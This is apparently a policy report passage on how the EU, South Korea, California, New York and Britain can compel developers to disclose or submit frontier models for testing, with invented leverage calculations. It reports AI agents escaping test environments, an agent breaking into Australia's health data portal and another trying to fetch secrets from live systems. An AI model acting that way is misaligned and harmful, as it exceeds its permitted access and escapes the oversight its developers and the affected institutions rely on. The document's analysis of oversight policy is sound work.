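The third step allows much broader access than any of the public voluntary agreements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to cover the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the test. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the testers' actions, so that the AI Office could use private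 tasks without revealing them to the developer.

The rules on experts could be harder to satisfy. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. A contract isn't automatically disqualifying, but many of the people best able to test a frontier model have recently worked with one of its developers. Apollo Research and METR, for example, both had teams inside OpenAI in late 2026. The Commission can avoid a lengthy search by appointing members of its own scientific panel.

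#### What a refusal would cost

A developer that refuses access, ignores an information request or breaks the Act's other rules for models can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* page puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

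Before fining the company, the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings, and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, and each step of its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. A fine is therefore more useful as a threat than as a way to get a model tested before the next version replaces it.

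Interim measures would be faster. In urgent cases, the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do so, it must find a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The detailed rules on evaluations followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office also gained a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

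The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, probably on Monday 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Office asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after launch. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but that was a Saturday. The 24 August date comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and his firm represents AI providers in their dealings with the Office.

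Mätzler adds that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some other kinds of AI system, a company may decline to answer a simple request. A model provider would be unwise to assume it can do the same, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with any request under Article 91.

In September, the Commission started to talk about stronger measures. On 11 September, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission was also building its own secure test environments and in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It would not say which models it planned to test. Unless it finishes these facilities, its right to obtain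 a model's weights will be of limited use because it will have nowhere safe to store them.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the incidents involving escaped agents the first test of enforcement. Virkkunen discussed them with the scientific panel on 9 October. In Lisbon a month later, she told journalists that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on Friday 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the questions covered how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions to October, so either its sources had the date slightly wrong or there was another exchange in between.

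Virkkunen's remarks also reveal a weakness in the duty to report incidents. She confirmed that the companies had filed reports, but said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The companies did not always know what their agents were doing, and they can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Heavier fines would therefore solve only part of this problem.

The Commission had the companies' replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, but a spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company, and there is no public sign that it has used Article 92 to evaluate a model. In its first four months of enforcement, the EU got as far as the third duty in the table.

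#### Whether the Act reaches a model still in testing

The companies may have a good defence, because the agents escaped during tests and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies in these cases.

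Punto Informatico quotes a partial answer from a Commission official, who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The distinction is convenient for regulators, but the definition does not mention escapes.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. That duty would mean little if it began only after development had finished. Bloomberg's sources mention a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The argument is easier to make about a model that later goes on sale in Europe than about one that is never released, and only the Court of Justice can settle it.

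### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Its safety duties cover AI systems whose training took at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

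A foreign company without an office in Korea has to appoint a domestic representative if, in the previous year, it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), at least 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months. The representative submits the company's safety results and deals with the ministry, so officials have someone in Korea who is obliged to respond to them.

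If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, inspect the company's premises and order it to correct the problem. The Act does not expressly let officials run a developer's model, or require the developer to supply one before launch. It gives Korea's institute a statutory basis, which AISI and CAISI both lack, but no right to conduct tests.

The penalties are small. A company that fails to appoint a representative or ignores a corrective order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, this is 0.003% of revenue, a thousandth of what the EU's percentage would allow. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so foreign developers were unlikely to be fined in 2026. Many will probably comply anyway, since appointing a representative costs little and an open dispute with the ministry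 could harm their business in Korea.

### State laws in the United States

#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played in them, though the law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

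Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

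The law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round its controls can also count, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not meet either condition. A foreign government that copied the law would do well to widen the definition.

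Foreign institutes can already use the documents that California requires developers to publish. Korea's institute, for example, could read a developer's report on the day a model launches, compare it with the developer's framework and ask about anything missing. It would not see the incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law, but California's Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymised summaries of them each year from 2027.

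#### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, and it uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

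Neither law requires an outside audit. California added laws on AI auditors in 2026, and Illinois has a frontier measure, SB 315. Audits could help foreign governments if auditors published enough of their findings, because an independent check would make a company's report more believable. But a foreign institute reading an audit commissioned under state law would still be relying on the auditor's conclusions rather than its own.

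#### Whether federal action has blocked these laws

In December 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress does not appear to have passed the limits on state legislation proposed in the draft Great American AI Act, and no court appears to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Congress or a court could still block either law, so a foreign government that relies on Californian reports would be wise to ask developers to send it copies directly as well.

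### The laws compared

| Law | Who is covered | What the developer must disclose | Who may test the model | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for systemic risk | Providers of models on the EU market, usually trained with more than 10^25 operations | Test results and other documents on request, serious incidents, and a public summary of training data | The developer, and the AI Office or its experts if the Commission demands access | Enforceable since August 2026. Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but no set date for an official test | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
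| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. Large foreign companies also need a representative | Results of its risk management, sent to the ministry | The developer. The ministry has no express power to run tests | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | 30 million won |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | A public framework, a public report on each new model, and incidents | The developer and any evaluators it chooses | In force since January 2026. Report due by launch, incidents within 15 days or 24 hours | $1 million per violation |
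| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, with the same thresholds as California | A public framework and incidents | The developer and any evaluators it chooses | From January 2027. Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Whether any law guarantees a test before release

When the EU's powers took effect, Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". This claim has some support. The Commission may receive notice of a powerful model during training, and it considers that systemic-risk duties begin once the model passes the threshold. The implementing rules also let the Commission keep a model off the market in an emergency.

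But Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model but does not require it to, and only on the two grounds described above. It contains no special procedure for unreleased models. The Act's definition excludes models still in research, and a Commission official has said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing. A developer could challenge an early demand for access for these reasons, and the outcome would be uncertain. At best, the Commission has a disputed power to test some models before release.

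The laws come close to guaranteeing that somebody tests the model. A developer that has signed the EU's Code must assess the model's risks before launch, usually with outside help, and one covered by SB 53 must publish a summary of its assessments by the time the model launches. In both cases the developer runs the process and picks the evaluators. Government institutes still depend on voluntary agreements to test models before launch.

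It is also doubtful that the AI Act would have helped with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic initially offered the model only to organisations in the United States, so it had probably not placed the model on the EU market. If the US government had imposed an export control like the one in June, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to give the AI Office access. A US company that had to choose between a fine in Europe and prosecution at home would almost certainly obey its own government.

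To guarantee testing before launch, a law would have to require access by a set date and forbid the launch until the testers had finished or their time had run out. None of these four laws does this. A developer in Europe can notify the Commission, complete its own assessment and launch the model before the AI Office has asked to see it.

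## Mandatory evaluation in a country with limited leverage

A country can pass a law that orders foreign developers to submit their models for testing, but whether they obey will depend on its leverage, meaning what it can give them or withhold from them. The EU can threaten to shut a developer out of a market of about 450 million people. Britain has about 70 million people, and a developer probably earns far less in Kenya or Singapore than in the EU or Britain.

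Britain is the most useful case because in late 2026 a committee of MPs asked for powers over developers, the government added an AI clause to a cybersecurity bill, and opponents warned that regulation was already keeping new models out of the country. In an October speech quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain's reliance on technology from abroad is now "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power".

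### Where leverage comes from

| Source of leverage | Duties it could support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in the country | Any duty, up to a test before launch, because the government can forbid sales | The developer can leave, and local customers then lose the model |
| Public procurement | Test results, incident reports and access for official testers, written into contracts | The government needs another supplier to turn to |
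| Rules for operators of essential services | Proof of independent testing, incident reports, and limits on how operators use a model | The rules bind the customer and reach the developer only indirectly |
| Local staff and data centres | Inspections, interviews and orders to shut a system down | The model and the records may be abroad |
| Liability in local courts | Compensation, and disclosure of test records during a lawsuit | Courts act after the harm and may struggle to collect from a foreign company |
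| Testing skill | None by itself, though it encourages developers to give access voluntarily | The developer can use other testers |

A company's sales in a country can give the government there some influence over it, even without a law on AI. When Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in Britain in 2026, it changed its consumer terms after talks with the Competition and Markets Authority. It also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). But Meta gave up little by making these concessions. New consumer terms reveal no secrets and give the US government little to object to, so this is weak evidence that Meta would hand over an unreleased model.

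A government can ask for more as a customer than as a regulator, because suppliers enter contracts voluntarily. A ministry could require AISI to test each new version of a model before civil servants use it, but the supplier has to believe that the ministry would otherwise buy elsewhere. Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* reports that a Commons committee called the public sector's reliance on a few American suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a "clear vulnerability". A testing condition that applied to every bidder would probably comply with the procurement clause in Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind.

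Rules for essential services have a legal advantage, because the power companies and hospitals that must obey them are in the country. In the summer of 2026 the British government proposed powers to make such operators add security measures, phase out a supplier's products or stop buying them, according to ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. Ministers were thinking of vendors with links to hostile states, and banning an American AI company's products would cause a serious diplomatic row. A milder rule could let hospitals use only models that an independent evaluator has tested. Even that would leave out most businesses, since the bill covers only 12 sectors.

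Data centres are a more direct target. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency (*Alex Sobel's amendment*). Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, and could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the plan but the government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The power might help if a system in Britain were attacking other computers, but it would do little to help AISI obtain a model, because a developer can serve British customers from another country. Britain has more leverage over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, although its parent company is American.

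Courts can pressure a developer through its customers. According to Legal 500, Britain's financial regulator has made clear that firms remain responsible for their own obligations when they rely on someone else's AI agent. A bank that may have to pay for a model's mistakes has good reason to ask the developer for test results and to insist on approving new functions before they go live. The bank's lawyers can obtain these terms without officials negotiating with the developer.

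Testing skill gives AISI a different kind of leverage from the other sources. Developers benefit from AISI's help because it finds weaknesses they want to fix. But if a developer decides it can do without that help, AISI has nothing else to threaten it with.

### When a developer would obey

A simple calculation shows how these pressures combine. It is an illustration, and all the figures in it are invented. Suppose a country requires a developer to submit its new model for testing. The developer considers six quantities, in millions of pounds except for the probability:

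- R is what it earns in the country after its ordinary costs.
- C = 40 is the cost of complying, mainly staff time and a later launch.
- L = 20 is the expected loss from secrets leaking during the test.
- H = 150 is the cost of displeasing its home government.
- F = 500 is the fine for ignoring the law.
- p = 0.5 is the probability that it actually has to pay the fine.

Complying costs C + L + H = 210, while ignoring the law costs pF = 250 on average. The developer complies only if R and pF are both greater than 210. If R is lower, complying would lose money, and if pF is lower, the developer does better to stay and risk the fine. The table shows what it would have left after each choice.

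| Choice | Large market, R = 300 | Small market, R = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 90 | −150 |
| Ignore the law | 50 | −190 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 |

The developer complies in the large market but withdraws from the small one. Increasing the small market's fine tenfold would make no difference, because a developer that has left doesn't pay it.

Compliance in the large market is fairly fragile. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected fine drops to 200, and ignoring the law becomes the better choice. p depends on whether officials notice the breach, win in court and collect the money. A local office or data centre helps with collection because it gives the court something to seize.

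Most of the cost of complying comes from H, and the country has little control over H. Without H, a market worth slightly more than £60 million would be enough to make complying worthwhile. In June 2026, when the US government threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties, H was in effect too large for any foreign market to outweigh.

A small country can make compliance more likely by asking for less. Suppose it only wants copies of safety reports that the developer has already written, with C = 5, L = 5 and H = 10. The total is 20, so the developer would comply even at R = 60, and a fine of just over £40 million would be enough to deter a refusal.

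The calculation leaves out a developer's option to withhold one model and keep selling the others, in which case R is only what that model would have earned. Anthropic, for example, could leave Britain out of the Mythos 5.1 launch and keep selling its other models there. The government could respond by threatening the developer's whole business in the country, but it would have to be willing to do without all of the developer's models. That would be hard for British officials, who use American models to find flaws in their own systems. The calculation also leaves out that a developer may comply at a loss because it expects the market to grow or fears that other countries will copy how this one treats it.

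### What the Commons committee recommended

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's protection against dangerous AI, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain models. The committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when officials and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

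The last problem would remain even if every developer cooperated with AISI's tests. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, according to the Society for Computers and Law (SCL). But the committee found that companies set their own, differing thresholds for what counts as unsafe, and that each company decides whether it has met its own.

MPs called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and for a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, delay or forbid a launch, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Important changes to a system would trigger a new assessment.

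#### Independent verification

Developers of high-risk systems would have to support their claims with evidence and give independent evaluators what SCL calls "meaningful access". An American company might agree to this more readily than to direct access for AISI, because outsiders rather than officials would run the tests. If Britain accepted the work of an evaluator in the United States with American staff, the developer would not have to release its model to a foreigner, and US export controls would be less of an obstacle. In the illustration, both L and H would fall.

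The British government would get less in return. The evaluator might not have access to British secrets about weapons, and the developer could insist on removing passages from the report. Ministers would also need a rule about who picks the evaluator and who pays. Accenture, one of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, was already a business partner of Anthropic.

#### A regulator separate from AISI

The committee's division of labour is useful in practice because developers' engineers might be less open with an institute that could fine their employer. AISI could also keep reporting that a result was uncertain without having to decide whether the model may be sold.

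But the new regulator would need people who understand the tests, and they are scarce. If it relied on AISI for its evidence, companies might treat every conversation with AISI as a conversation with the regulator. Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, took the opposite approach. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, his three amendments to the cybersecurity bill concerned statutory powers for AISI itself. Giving AISI such powers would be quicker than creating a new body but would put the existing cooperation at greater risk. For Britain, the committee's plan seems better, provided that the law says which of AISI's findings the regulator may see. A country with only eight specialists, however, could not sensibly divide them between two organisations.

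#### The limits of British powers

The committee recognises that most leading developers are beyond Britain's "jurisdictional reach". This weakens some of its recommendations more than others. A British regulator could stop a company from selling a model in Britain, but an order to pause training in Texas would have little effect unless the company feared losing its British customers. Nearly all of the proposed powers over foreign developers depend on how much those developers want to keep their British customers.

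A law would still have some value when a developer doesn't want to leave. Its managers could no longer treat a request from AISI as a favour, and they could tell the US government that they had a legal obligation. Ministers would also have to explain to Parliament why they had not used their powers. At present they don't have to say which developers cooperate. In 2024, another Commons committee reported that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before launch, and asked the next government to name any company that had refused (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

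#### The government's answer

The government does not appear to have published a formal reply as of early December 2026. It normally has two months to respond to a committee report, so a reply would be due in mid-January.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a different committee of MPs on 30 November that developers should disclose risks, report incidents promptly and let independent experts check how they manage those risks. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* mentions no promise of a law requiring this or of a power to demand models. But the pressure on him was growing. He told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

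### The AI clause in Britain's cybersecurity bill

The government could use a bill already in Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates 2018 rules requiring essential services to protect their computer systems. In his speech on 12 October, Narayan promised amendments on identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The government tabled an AI amendment on 19 October.

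#### Two readings of the clause

Press accounts disagree about what the clause allows.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the bill as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. She explains that a developer could fall within the bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model, even an open-weight one.

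Jack Miller's LBC article, *Cyber security*, describes something much narrower. He writes that the clause lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller's company, HelmGuard, monitored its own agents and found one trying to fetch secrets from its live systems. The company's defences stopped the agent, so there was no incident, and any report to the government would have been voluntary. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

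Both writers have an interest in the argument. Smith opposes the clause and wrote within days of its publication. Miller wants stricter rules and works for a company that would probably benefit from them. According to Telecompaper, the government's stated purpose for the amendment was to help officials understand how AI security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, which fits Miller's reading better.

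The two accounts may also be less contradictory than they look. Officials investigating an incident might need to test the model to find out why it behaved as it did, so a power triggered by an incident could lead to a test of a foreign company's model. Neither account describes a routine right for AISI to test models before release.

#### Who the bill could reach

The bill's reach over foreign companies is not new. As the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explained when the government introduced it, regulators can designate an operator of essential services whether or not it is established in the UK. To be a critical supplier, a company must meet several tests, which Cyber Exchange's *What are the key areas of focus* sets out from the original version:

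- It supplies goods or services to a business that the bill regulates.
- It relies on computer networks or systems to do so.
- A failure or attack affecting those systems could disrupt the service that the business provides.
- The disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life in some part of the UK.

A developer whose model helps to run the electricity grid could meet all of these, but one whose model only drafts the grid operator's emails probably would not. The position of open-weight developers is less certain than Smith suggests, because an energy company can download a model and run it without relying on the developer's systems.

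The bill would be harder to apply to an unreleased model, because nobody in Britain is using it yet. The developer might already be a critical supplier because of an earlier model, but officials would still have to show that the bill lets them examine the new one. The clause would probably not have helped AISI with Mythos 5.1, which had not caused a known incident in Britain.

#### Penalties and progress

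Smith mentions sanctions for companies that refuse to cooperate but gives no amounts. The size of a fine matters less than whether Britain could collect it. A developer with large British customers and a London office would have to take even a moderate fine seriously, but a developer that only offers free downloads from abroad could ignore a large fine.

According to Miller, the Lords had added AI agents to the bill and MPs had then debated it, so it had reached the last stage, when the two Houses must agree on a single text. Smith complained that the government had introduced the clause at the final point for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament very little time to examine it. This is a fair criticism of a power that could affect companies worldwide.

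After the bill becomes law, ministers must still consult industry and write more detailed rules in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper. Taylor Wessing thought ministers' powers to expand the regime in this way were arguably more significant than the security duties in the bill. Some members of the Lords were also worried about such powers. An amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, published by UK Parliament, would have stopped ministers from using regulations to change what official reports on the law must cover. Whether Smith or Miller was right may therefore depend on the later rules.

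*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were also exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. A power to restrict access could protect British networks, but it would not matter to a developer that had already decided not to sell in Britain.

### Whether testing duties would delay new models

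The main objection to mandatory testing is that developers will launch late or not at all. Smith cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith attributes the British figure to "regulatory friction".

The comparison measures how often British and European customers got a model later than Americans or never got it. Apparently, more than nine in ten releases were not affected in Britain. The headline figures count delays and refusals to launch together, although a two-week wait does much less damage than never getting the model.

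Britain did not legally require developers to submit models for testing, so such a requirement can't explain the British figure of 7%. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may be responsible. There may also be commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or a decision to treat Europe as one region. If developers sometimes hold a model back from Britain because they are holding it back from the EU, then EU law accounts for part of the British figure.

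The difference between the two figures is more relevant, but it is only four percentage points. If Britain copied all of the EU's rules and developers treated it the same way, about four more releases in every hundred would arrive late or not at all. Those rules cover privacy and competition as well as AI, so a testing duty alone might have a smaller effect. The effect could also be larger, since the EU does not require an official test before launch. Neither figure is much of a guide to a country like Kenya, where a developer has less to lose by staying away.

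Delays do have a downside. Smith gives the example of a security flaw that someone found in October with OpenAI's tools. The flaw was in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. This example is weaker than it seems, because British websites can install the fix no matter where the flaw was found. The British government's own systems are a better example. Infosecurity Magazine reports that officials used frontier models at internal events to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software. Nobody abroad was going to do that for them, and a late launch in Britain would let attackers elsewhere use the models first.

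The committee replies that people won't adopt AI unless they trust it. Using estimates by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. According to SCL's summary, the committee argues that safeguards would give businesses, especially small ones, the confidence to use AI. This is plausible, but the £400 billion figure doesn't measure how much of the gain depends on trust, or how much a testing law would increase that trust.

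Avoiding regulation did not guarantee Britain early access to frontier models in 2026. The two longest known interruptions to its access that year, the June export controls and the exclusion from Mythos 5.1, came from American decisions, and Britain had no testing law on either occasion. A British testing law could still add to the delays caused by American decisions.

Parliament could design the duty to limit the damage:

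- It could cover only the few models likely to be better than existing ones at hacking or weapons design, and leave minor updates alone.
- Testing could take place before the worldwide launch, as AISI's voluntary tests usually have, so that British customers would not have to wait longer than anyone else.
- The law could set a deadline, perhaps 20 business days, after which the developer may launch even if the testers haven't finished.

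The deadline gives a developer a reason to supply the model late or answer questions slowly. The period should therefore begin only when the testers have working access and the documents they need. Ministers would also have to decide what happens if an American agency insists on testing first and uses up most of the time.

### Australia and Canada

An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's health data portal, the kind of incident that Britain's clause is meant to address. Narayan warned that a similar attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable".

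The breach supports making developers report incidents more clearly than it supports giving the government power to test models. Australian officials would benefit from a rule requiring a developer to tell them within days if one of its agents has entered a government system. The developer could comply at low cost, and the United States would have little reason to object to a company warning an ally about a break-in by its own product. The rule would work only if the developer noticed the break-in, and the EU's experience suggests that developers sometimes don't. Australia would therefore also need to monitor its own networks for AI agents, which it could do without anyone's permission.

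Australia can rely on Britain for some of its testing under their memorandum, and Britain's proposed limits on sharing information abroad would not exclude Australia. Australia could get more from this arrangement than from a law requiring access to models, because OpenAI might respond to such a law by withholding a model from Australian customers.

Britain's proposed limits would not exclude Canada either, though Canada has had less practice than Australia at running tests. Canadian companies use many of the same American models as Californian companies, often in English, so the reports that developers write for California would need little adaptation. Those reports would probably include less about how well a model's safeguards work in Canadian French. That is a good subject for Canada's own tests, which it can run on released models.

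### Options for a small country

The table lists the options in order of how much they require of a country, from the least to the most.

| Option | What the country needs | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Accept disclosures made under foreign laws | One or two people who can read the reports critically | The developer's own test results and risk assessments |
| Publish the names of developers that refuse a request | Willingness to embarrass them | Some pressure, and a public record of who cooperates |
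| Put testing terms in government contracts | Enough spending to matter, and an alternative supplier | Test results, incident reports and perhaps access |
| Set rules for essential services | A regulator for each sector | Proof of testing for the most sensitive uses |
| Require incident reports and answers to questions | A law, and a local representative to receive the demands | Facts that the developer has not published |
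| Require independent verification before sale | A market worth keeping, and suitable evaluators | An outsider's check on the developer's claims |
| Require access for official testers before release | A large market, skilled staff, secure computers and the home government's tolerance | The country's own findings |

Accepting foreign disclosures is the obvious first step. California already makes large developers publish reports on new frontier models, and the EU and South Korea require further documents that go only to officials. A small country could pass a short law requiring any developer that sells there to send it the same documents within, say, two weeks of filing them elsewhere. The developer would not have to write anything new, which is why C was only 5 in the cheaper version of the illustration.

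The request should go to the developer, which is usually free to share the documents, unlike the EU's AI Office. It may still withhold some material. A report to the AI Office may describe how the developer protects its model from theft, and the developer would want to know how Kenya, for example, would store that information. Kenya could accept a version without those details, as long as the developer marked what it had removed.

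Foreign disclosures have the same gaps as the laws behind them, and the Californian reports might stop if a court or Congress blocked the state's law. A country could protect itself by requiring the documents it wants under its own law and accepting a foreign filing wherever one exists. Developers would then still have to send those documents if California's law no longer applied.

Publishing refusals also takes few resources, though it works best on companies that care about their reputation in the country. An institute could list the models it asked to test, the date of each request and the developer's answer. It would have to give up some confidentiality, which Britain has been unwilling to do. The list would be fairer if it distinguished a developer that refused from one whose government had forbidden it to share the model.

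Contracts and rules for essential services let a country apply stronger conditions to fewer uses. A health ministry could refuse to connect an AI agent to patients' records until the developer showed that someone had tested the agent against hidden instructions in files. If the developer declined, the country would lose one product in one sector, and everyone else could keep using the model. The ministry's threat is therefore easier to believe than a threat to ban the model nationally.

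To require incident reports and information from foreign AI developers, a country needs a statute and a local representative of each developer on whom it can serve its demands. South Korea's requirement for a domestic representative is a good model, although the country's fines are too small to deter a large company. The regulator should also require reports of near misses, since these can be early signs of a serious failure.

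The last two options suit only countries that a developer would be reluctant to leave. Britain may be one of them, though nobody has published the figures needed to confirm this. It could start with independent verification, which is less likely to provoke the US government, and keep a power of access in reserve for developers that refuse. A developer would probably withdraw its model from Kenya or Singapore if either country tried one of these options, unless other countries made the same demand at the same time.

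## Setting common requirements with other countries

If Kenya or Singapore alone insisted on testing a model before release, the developer would probably leave that market. But if several small countries made the same demand and accepted the same test, the developer would lose more sales by refusing, and agreeing would take no more work than complying with one country's demand.

### How small markets add up

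In the invented single-country calculation, the developer withdrew from a small market (R = 60) because complying would have cost £210 million. Of that, £60 million came from the test itself, including delay and possible leaks (C + L), and £150 million came from the home government's displeasure (H).

Suppose five such countries set one requirement, appoint one tester and impose one joint fine, which is as large and as likely to be paid as before. Their markets are together worth 300, the same as the large market in the earlier calculation, so the developer complies.

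The countries need the shared tester as well as the combined market. If each country ran its own test, the developer would pay C and L five times. With H, the total would be 450, more than it earns in all five countries.

| Arrangement | Earnings at stake (£ million) | Cost of complying (£ million) | Does the developer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 60 | 210 | No |
| Five countries, five tests | 300 | 450 | No |
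| Five countries, one shared test | 300 | 210 | Yes |
| The same group after two members leave | 180 | 210 | No |
| Five countries, one shared test, H = 300 | 300 | 360 | No |

The group can survive losing one member, but not two. A developer could therefore try to break it up by offering two governments separate deals on better terms, so members would be wise to rule out such deals at the start.

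A strong objection from the home government is harder to deal with. If H rises to 300, complying costs the developer 360, a net loss of 60. It would do better to stay without complying and risk the fine, and a much heavier fine would only drive it out. Two more members would raise R to 420, enough to cover the cost, but the group would also have to raise its fine above £720 million. H might not stay at 300, however, because Washington could see seven countries acting together as a greater threat than five, or it could find seven allies harder to punish.

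Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea together have a little over 310 million people, about 70% of the EU's population. That suggests a market developers would want to keep, although nobody has published what they earn there.

### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to build a much larger group through the G20, whose members include most of the world's largest economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. These would ensure the "transparency and access" that governments need.

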